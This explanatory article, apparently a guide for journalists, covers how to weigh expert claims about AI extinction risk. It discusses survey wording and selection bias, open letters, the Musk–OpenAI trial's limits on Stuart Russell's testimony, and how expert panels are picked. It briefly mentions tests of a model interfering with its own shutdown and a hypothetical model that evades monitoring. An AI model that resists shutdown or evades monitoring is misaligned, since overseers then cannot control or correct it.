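Using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers' median answer was 5% and the audience's was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Self-selection can also skew a survey of published AI researchers, where it is harder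 to notice than in an audience that is clearly not a panel of experts.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 survey. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and its work is the source of many headlines about what they believe. It defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or journal. The first two rounds drew on NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones on six venues. The surveys therefore give a graduate student with one paper on image compression the same weight as a Turing laureate, and they leave out specialists in pandemics.

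Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's venues still left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond because they have less email to answer.

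In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in AI Impacts' survey, about 15% of those contacted. Their median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, a figure that is still widely quoted but out of date. AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

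The median doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. He overstates the disagreement when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything, but a reader who learns only that "researchers say 10%" will wrongly assume that they agree.

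These are the most recent answers from a large sample of conference authors, but the authors gave them 21 months before publication and well before the Hugging Face break-in. The team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Readers can therefore learn little from the survey about the employees whose warnings were widely reported in autumn 2026.

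### How wording moved the answers

AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways and assigned each respondent one version at random. The table shows the median answers from 2023.

| What respondents judged the probability of | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% |
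| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be more probable than one from AI advances overall. Researchers nevertheless gave loss of control the higher median probability, perhaps because naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 49% of respondents say 10% or more and nearly everyone else says 5% or less. The median is then 5%. If two in every hundred respondents move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Something like this probably happened between the last two surveys. The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to report that researchers' fear of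 extinction had doubled.

Wording had a much larger effect on predictions of when AI will overtake people. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2024 survey, respondents expected a 50% chance of this by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the dates should be close together. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They note that respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

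Survey forecasts also depend on the form in which respondents give their answers. In 2023, when respondents named the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, their answers put it 17 years away. When others gave the chance for particular years, the result was 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

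The most extreme example is an experiment by Karger's team, discussed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team told one group of respondents about some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in" some number. Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that researchers who wrote 5% in her own surveys had such a tiny number in mind, since they would more naturally have written 0% or 1%. She also knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared. Both points are reasonable, but estimates that can change this much with the way a question is asked are not firm.

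### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

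Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ she adds that people had often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried. If that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, so it is useful to know that it is false. She does not claim the numbers are reliable forecasts.

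Dietterich's objection applies to some of the questions more than others. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity, which assumes that such AI will exist. A careless writer could present the answers as estimates of the overall risk, which also depends on whether such AI ever arrives. The three questions in the table do not make this assumption, so a respondent who thinks human-level AI is impossible can answer zero. Dietterich is right, though, that respondents did not have to carry out a risk analysis or give reasons. The survey measures what researchers believe, and a reader who wants to know whether they are right still has to look at the arguments.

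### The people who did not answer

Dietterich's refusal also shows how the sample could be biased. If sceptics decline because the questions annoy them, the people who respond will be more worried than the field as a whole.

Nonresponse could in principle change the result completely. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more across the three wordings. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers responded, so the people known to hold that view make up about 5% of those invited, and the views of the 90% or so who didn't respond are unknown.

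Grace's defence rests mainly on how her team recruits people. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents to take part. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few people left when extinction came up. Most importantly, activists rushing to take part cannot explain why the median stayed at 5% among people who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

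This is good evidence that worried researchers were not overrepresented in the survey. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people who find the subject silly stayed away, because they could also have thought little about it. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts invited those who declined in 2024 to explain why, but only 12 did. Two of them mentioned fears about the consequences of such research, such as drawing attention away from present risks to long-term ones.

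Some groups answered less often for reasons that had little to do with risk. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would have raised the survey's overall estimate. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

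If researchers who put the risk of permanent catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% in the survey would correspond to about 34% of the conference authors invited. Even with a bias that large, the survey is strong evidence that worry is common in the field. But it can't show whether the typical researcher would say 3% or 10%.

### Surveys that give a different picture

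Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of advanced systems. Most were concerned about who uses today's systems and what harm follows.

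This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. An open question shows what people think of first, while asking for a probability makes them consider a possibility they might never have raised. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan's survey had a 4% response rate, so nonresponse is a larger problem for it than for the AI Impacts survey.

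In March 2025, the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A large majority also opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until people can fully control AGI. The survey did not ask for a probability of extinction, so it doesn't show that experts dismiss the fears about AI, though a journalist could cite it that way and cite the AI Impacts survey for the opposite claim. Someone who expects AGI to need new methods can still consider it dangerous, and someone who fears it can think that a halt would be unworkable.

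Findings that recur in different samples deserve more trust. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 conference authors in 2019, and 68% wanted the field to give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more safety research. The results were similar even though chatbots had transformed public debate between the two surveys.

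### Who enters the field and who stays out

Surveys that ask only people who have studied extinction risk closely will tend to overrepresent those who were already worried about it. Worried people are more likely to enter safety research, while people who find the danger silly tend to work on something else. Worried people also have more reason to read about the danger, which may explain some of Field's results.

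Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young researchers find the danger from AI credible. Half of those 100 enter safety research, along with nine of the other 900. The new field has 59 members, and 50 of them, or 85%, believe in the danger. They believed in it before they studied it, so their agreement would be just as high if the danger were imaginary.

Selection also affects interviews with safety researchers. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to 17 of them and warned that everyone he had approached already accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk. In autumn 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at around 50% and another put it at at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*,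 Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, because those who expect it to achieve little are less likely to make a career of it. That would make powerful AI seem nearer. It could also make AI seem safer, since people who expect AI to kill them are unlikely to want a career building it.

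Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues extend the criticism of the safety field in their 2024 paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, arguing that the field grew out of overlapping communities interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. People in the field meet on the same web forums, get career advice from the same organisations, enter the same prize competitions and cite each other's forecasts. Philanthropists who share their concerns have paid for much of this. On this account, agreement within the field partly reflects how the community recruits and rewards people. AI Impacts has received money from the same circle, according to Scientific American.

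A defender can reply that every new field has founders, funders and regular meeting places, and that climate scientists also know each other. The origin of a belief does not show that it is false. The community is also less uniform than the criticism suggests. In the 17 interviews, seven people broadly accepted the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI and two explicitly rejected it, and the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. The community's influence also cannot explain the warnings of extinction from Hinton, who became famous for other work long before he made them, or the answers of conference authors who had hardly thought about the subject and still put the risk at 5%.

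These replies answer the charge that funding alone produced the worry. But Ahmed's account is still a reason not to count the views of a hundred safety researchers as a hundred independent opinions. The same goes for sceptics who trained in the same departments and repeat the same few objections.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language processing, asking for their own views and for a guess at how many others would agree. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field believed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17% of respondents actually believed this. When Marks says that senior employees at AI companies are the most concerned, or a sceptic says that hardly anyone serious believes in the danger, a journalist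 should treat the claim as one person's impression until a survey has tested it.

### What a thousand signatures are worth

An open letter is weaker evidence of what experts believe than a survey is, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and chose not to sign. A letter that 1,000 of 2,000 readers signed looks the same as one that 1,000 of 100,000 signed.

People who sign an open letter also endorse only its text. The 2023 statement on extinction was a judgement about priorities, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. Its brevity helped it attract many signers but makes it hard to tell how much they agree on.

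*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the warnings deserve to be taken seriously because so many leading experts signed them, many of them independent of the industry. Independence from industry removes one motive for error, but people with different employers can still make the same mistake if they relied on the same papers and were persuaded by the same colleagues.

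Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that n people each estimate something, that they are equally accurate on average, and that r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one person's mistake says nothing about anyone else's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. Averaging independent estimates cancels out much of the error, but averaging cannot remove the part that everyone shares. The average of the n estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

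n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 signers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 divided by 200.8, or about five. The table shows other cases.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

However many people sign, their signatures never count for more than 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the first ten signers provide most of the evidence, and the next 990 add less than one and a half independent opinions. Five people whose errors were unrelated to the signers' and to each other's would add as much evidence as all thousand signers, so a few signatures from another discipline can add more than hundreds from the same one.

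Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, and 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring it would require knowing how wrong each researcher is. Knowing how much they agree isn't enough, because people also agree when they are all correct. The formula also leaves out selection, so it cannot correct for a letter that only worried people would sign.

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" probably has a high r. Its signers worked at AI laboratories, so they may know about systems that outsiders have not seen, which is a good reason to read the letter. But colleagues at one laboratory see the same internal results and discuss them with each other. If those results are misleading, they will probably mislead everyone who relies on them. The letter is best treated as a report from a few well-placed groups, and a journalist can add to it by asking a signer what they have seen.

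Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives an extreme example of shared error. He put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements, because they probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts. Counting the models as 241 more experts would mean counting the original researchers again. Human respondents may also echo earlier polls, since anyone who has read that the typical researcher says 5% has a respectable answer ready.

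### Checking a headline

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that "more than half of those questioned" favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll by the news site Cybernews that seems to be the source of this figure. Readers can ask the following questions about any headline like "half of AI experts say".

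1. Whom did the pollsters count as experts? Cybernews accepted people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that no other specialist had reviewed.
2. How many people answered, and how many did the pollsters invite? Cybernews had 103 respondents. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so "more than half" of the sample could be less than half of the field.
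3. What were the possible answers? Nearly 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted to slow development, so a majority for "slowing or stopping" presumably combines two answers. AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower one, while another 34% chose a faster one.
4. How bad is the outcome in question? In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.
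5. Is the number a median, a mean or a share of people? Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* turned the median of very different guesses into a joint finding. IFLScience called the same 5% the mean, which was really 16.2%.
6. When did people answer? Views from December 2024 can appear in a story from September 2026.
7. What else did the same people say? Almost half of the Cybernews sample expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.
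8. Could the respondents have learned their answer from each other, or from an earlier headline?
9. Does their work teach them anything about this particular claim? Half of AI researchers agreeing that models will soon write most software is better evidence than half of them agreeing that governments will fail to respond.

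## How courts and public bodies choose experts and handle their interests

A court or public body usually has to explain in writing why a person qualifies as an expert, while a newspaper can quote anyone as one. In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, had to decide what a leading AI researcher could tell a jury about the dangers of AI.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and others, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. Stuart Russell was his lawyers' only expert witness on AI technology itself, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). Russell's job was to explain why a race to build AGI makes it harder for any company to be careful, not to assess OpenAI's safety policies in detail.

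### The American rule on expert evidence

Federal courts decide whether to admit an expert under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A witness can qualify by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so nobody needs a degree. In the current wording, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces gives it, the side that calls the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

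1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. The expert used reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges also rely on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision in a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether other specialists generally accepted an expert's method. The Court kept that as one consideration and added others. The table applies them to two claims about AI.

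| Consideration | How often a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test | The probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Can people test the claim? | Yes, by repeating the test | No |
| Have other specialists reviewed it before publication? | Sometimes | They have reviewed some of the arguments, but the figures are mostly personal guesses |
| Is there a known error rate? | Researchers can estimate one from the number of runs | No |
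| Are there standards for how to do it? | Some | No |
| Does the field accept the method? | Broadly | There is no agreed method |

The list is flexible, and in 1999 the Supreme Court told judges to apply the same approach to experts who rely on practical experience, such as engineers. A p(doom) estimate would do badly on every item in the list. But the judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded the extinction figures in Russell's report for a simpler reason.

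### Why the jury did not hear about extinction

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on 13 March, the company's lawyers did not dispute his academic credentials but said his opinions lacked adequate scientific authority and were simply his personal views.

Gonzalez Rogers mostly disagreed in her 25 March ruling, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on its safety. She let him testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded only his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

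Russell had supported that opinion with probabilities of human extinction. OpenAI's lawyer said at the hearing that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3% a year for ten years, or about 10% to 26% over the decade. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that there was a risk, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own. This concession was decisive because an expert, the judge wrote, cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay", meaning someone who simply passes on what others have said outside court. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence, which is a separate ground for exclusion under Rule 403.

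The March ruling was therefore about the basis of the opinion, not its relevance. The judge had already rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions were irrelevant.

On 30 April the judge restricted Russell's testimony further, for a different reason. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe, and he argued that she had barred only numerical estimates. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she answered that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the case was about breach of charitable trust. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and reports that she added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

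One remark from that exchange could suggest that she also found the danger implausible. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible". I would not put much weight on the word "credible", because the same article gets her surname wrong and quotes her as saying that Musk is "eviscerating" a company, where other reports have "creating". It also quotes her as saying "There are risks, sure."

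Neither ruling rejected the science of AI extinction. The April ruling did not address expertise. The March ruling makes the useful point that repeating someone else's number does not make it an expert opinion, even when the person repeating it is well qualified.

The judge's treatment of another witness shows that uncertainty was not the obstacle. Musk's expert C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist, estimated that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He based this on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders had once proposed for him, his stake in his own AI company, xAI, and his in-kind help. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method, but the judge admitted the estimate because the question was whether the method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with it. She had earlier called Wazzan's report "not particularly persuasive", according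 to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

Wazzan's range was very wide, but he had worked it out himself, and OpenAI's lawyers could question him about each step. Anyone who interviews an expert about p(doom) can ask whether the figure is the expert's own and how they got it. Wazzan's case also shows that a court's decision to admit someone's testimony means little.

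The judge gave Russell's opinion about incentives more credit than the psychology of expertise would justify. OpenAI said this rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so", but she accepted the opinion because of his long experience, his policy work and the evidence he cited of massive private investment in AI. His experience as a computer scientist should count for less on questions about how governments behave than on questions about how AI systems behave.

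Russell testified on 4 May. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he described dangers including racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments that draw some chatbot users into psychosis. He also spoke about cyberattacks and misaligned systems. The jury could therefore hear him on unemployment, which economists understand better, but not on how a misaligned system could end in catastrophe, the subject of much of his recent work. That makes sense for a case about a charity, but it is a poor use of his knowledge.

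On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments, so the verdict does not indicate whether the jurors believed Russell.

### How public bodies pick a panel

In a trial, each side picks its own experts and the other side tries to expose their weaknesses. An advisory panel has no opposing lawyer to do this, so the choice of members matters more.

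The European Union has published unusually detailed criteria. Its AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel to advise the regulators who enforce it. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact", according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

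- testing what general-purpose models can do and tend to do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- risks from misuse and deployment, including biological weapons and loss of control
- offensive hacking
- the security of the companies' own systems
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception and self-replication
- measuring the computing power used in training

This is sensible, because nobody is an expert in everything the danger involves. A virologist who knows little about neural networks could qualify through work on how AI affects biological risks, and a network security specialist could qualify without knowing any virology. The areas cover much less of how rival companies and governments behave under pressure, although the case for catastrophe depends heavily on that.

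The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain.

| | EU panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 members | 40 members | More than 100 contributors |
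| Who chooses | The European Commission, after a public call | The General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after a public call | Bengio chooses the writers, and governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel |
| Qualifications | PhD or equivalent experience, and scientific impact | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field | Left largely to those who choose |
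| Regional balance | At least four-fifths from the EU and three associated countries, with one to three from each | No more than two people of the same nationality | Advisers from about 30 countries |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or contract with a provider of AI systems | Members must declare conflicts of interest | Company staff may comment on drafts |

Regional balance can conflict with choosing the most knowledgeable people. The EU's quotas leave at most 12 of the panel's 60 seats for people from the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the minimum and maximum for each country apply only if the panel can still cover the relevant fields. Quotas are still reasonable because a more varied panel may make fewer shared mistakes, and governments are more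 likely to trust advice from a panel that includes their own citizens.

Under the EU's rule on independence, Hubinger could not serve while Anthropic employs him, and LeCun might be ineligible because he now has his own AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023. Yudkowsky would have no conflict of this kind, but he would have to persuade the Commission that his experience is equivalent to a PhD and that his work has had scientific impact.

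Such a rule removes an obvious source of bias but also excludes the people who have seen unreleased systems. The EU partly makes up for this by letting the panel request company documents. If a third of the members support a request, the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) can either refuse it or have the Commission demand the documents from the company.

Applicants must declare paid and unpaid posts, advisory work and research support from the past five years, along with larger current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The requirement also covers non-profit organisations, so a safety researcher with a grant from a philanthropist worried about extinction would have to declare it, just as a consultant to a chip maker would have to declare that work.

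People have objected to the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report for different reasons. In February 2026, 117 countries in the General Assembly voted for the UN panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected mainly that the UN was exceeding its role, which is not evidence about whether it chose the right people. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report recorded a dissent in the 2024 interim edition, saying the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

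Choosing Bengio to lead that report is also open to question, because he is a party to the dispute. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI. In his favour, the report found that current systems cannot take control of humanity, and a chair who wanted only to alarm people would be unlikely to have published that.

### Who gains from a warning

The most common criticism of AI companies' warnings is that the companies issue them to win favourable regulation. A large company can afford licences, audits and lawyers, but a start-up or a group that gives its model away may not be able to, so strict rules could protect the companies that asked for them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

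LeCun made this charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When a US senator called for urgent regulation, LeCun told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who wanted open models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of the same strategy a month earlier. Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models.

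All three had interests of their own. LeCun still worked at Meta, which had released many open models, and he has since started a company to develop an alternative to the language models his rivals sell. Sacks came to the White House from a career in venture capital. Ng teaches AI commercially and invests in AI start-ups. People who sell AI or invest in it benefit if the public thinks it is safe, so the charge of self-interest can be made against either side. It also applies outside the industry, since Yudkowsky has a book to sell and safety organisations rely on donors who worry about AI risk.

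Musk's trial involved both kinds of interest. He presented himself as a guardian of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he thought he could control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The judge let OpenAI use evidence about xAI because Musk's credibility and "potential financial incentives" were directly at issue. The EU panel would disqualify an expert with a job at an AI company, but a court allows a witness with an interest to testify and lets the other side tell the jury about that interest.

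OpenAI was no more consistent. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI, in its motion to exclude Russell, called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist", although Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside him. The Midas Project, the campaign group that drew attention to this, was in its own dispute with OpenAI, which had sent it a sweeping demand for documents during the lawsuit. But anyone can check the group's point by comparing the motion with the list of signatures. The contrast shows that a company's statements about extinction can change with its needs, which makes them poor evidence about extinction. It does not prove that Altman was insincere in 2023, since lawyers write motions to win.

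Russell also had a financial interest. ABC News puts his fee at $5,000 an hour. AI Law Wiki's *News-May-04-2026* (2026), which relies on coverage by The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for his first 40 hours, and both figures could be right if the rate rose later. But he had been making the same warnings for years before Musk sued. When the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court in 1995, the judges gave more credit to expert opinions that grew out of earlier research than to opinions developed for the trial. The fee explains why Russell spent his time on the case, but it can't explain views he already held. Musk's lawyers chose him because they knew what he would say, which matters more than his fee.

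### What the person would have said anyway

It is easy to find people with a personal or professional interest in this dispute, so having one is not enough reason to dismiss someone. A better test is whether they would still make the same claim if it were false. If they would, their statement is hardly evidence for it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company has unpublished results showing that its newest model evades monitoring. An executive there says publicly that it does. The table gives invented figures for two cases, one where the company would gain from the warning because it wants strict rules, and one where it would lose sales.

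| | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Reader's belief after a warning | Reader's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company would gain | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Company would lose | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

The first executive is 1.5 times as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false, so the warning raises the odds that it is true from 1:4 to only 1.5:4. The other executive is ten times as likely to give it if it is true, so the odds rise to 10:4. Silence is evidence against a danger if the company would benefit from reporting one, but it hardly changes the odds if the company would lose sales by doing so.

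It is hard to decide what somebody's interest is. A company that warns about its own product may be seeking regulation, advertising how powerful the product is, protecting itself against later lawsuits, or trying to keep worried employees. It may also lose customers and invite investigations. Someone who assumes that every warning benefits the company will treat anything it says as confirming the regulatory-capture theory. A fairer test is to look at the specific rules the company supports. If they would bind it more than its smaller rivals, the theory's prediction was wrong.

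Statements against a person's interest deserve more trust, and American courts recognise this. They normally exclude reports of what an absent person said, but make an exception for a remark so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Musk made a similar statement when he testified. He agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and said yes when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI suffered from that risk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). The admission was awkward for xAI, but denying the risk would have undermined his lawsuit, so the admission went against his interests less than it seems to.

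### Resignations as evidence

Resigning can be a form of statement against interest, because it can harm a person's career. It is hard to see how Hinton's warnings after he left Google could have served the company. But his sacrifice was limited, because he was 75 and already wealthy, and he said his age was another reason to stop. The stronger evidence is that he was casting doubt on the value of his life's work, which few people do lightly.

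Coxon probably gave up more because leading AI companies usually pay researchers partly in shares that they earn over several years. A journalist who wants to weigh his resignation should find out what he lost by leaving when he did and whether he had another job waiting.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest example of the three because we know how much he expected to lose. He left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the arrangement became public, but when he refused, he did not know that it would.

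Acts like these are good evidence that the person is sincere, and strong evidence against the theory that every warning is marketing. They are much weaker evidence that the warning is true, because people have given up careers and fortunes for many mistaken beliefs. Resignations also get more attention than decisions to stay, since nobody reports on the researcher who saw the same results and found them reassuring. And leaving can bring rewards, such as public attention or a post at an organisation that shares the person's concerns.

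A resignation is most informative when the person could have learned something at work that outsiders cannot know. Others may be able to check it if the person says what it was. A general argument about superintelligence gains little support from the person's former job, because it was available to everyone before they left.

When readers have to take an expert's word for something, they should trust it less if the expert has an interest in the matter, but that interest doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. LeCun's argument that language models' errors must accumulate would be just as weak if he had no stake in a rival technology, and any biologist can check what Barnett and colleagues say about natural selection, even though they run an AI company. An interest does give readers a reason to ask what an argument leaves out, and the best person to ask is often someone with the opposite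 interest.

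## How to combine opposing experts into one judgement

A journalist can question a builder and a theorist, look into their records and interests, and find that they still contradict each other. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what a novice should do then. Goldman's novice knows too little about the subject to rely on their own opinion when choosing between two experts, and cannot become an expert first. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople can only trust experts blindly. Goldman thought they could sometimes do better, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help.

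| Evidence | What a layperson can get on AI risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
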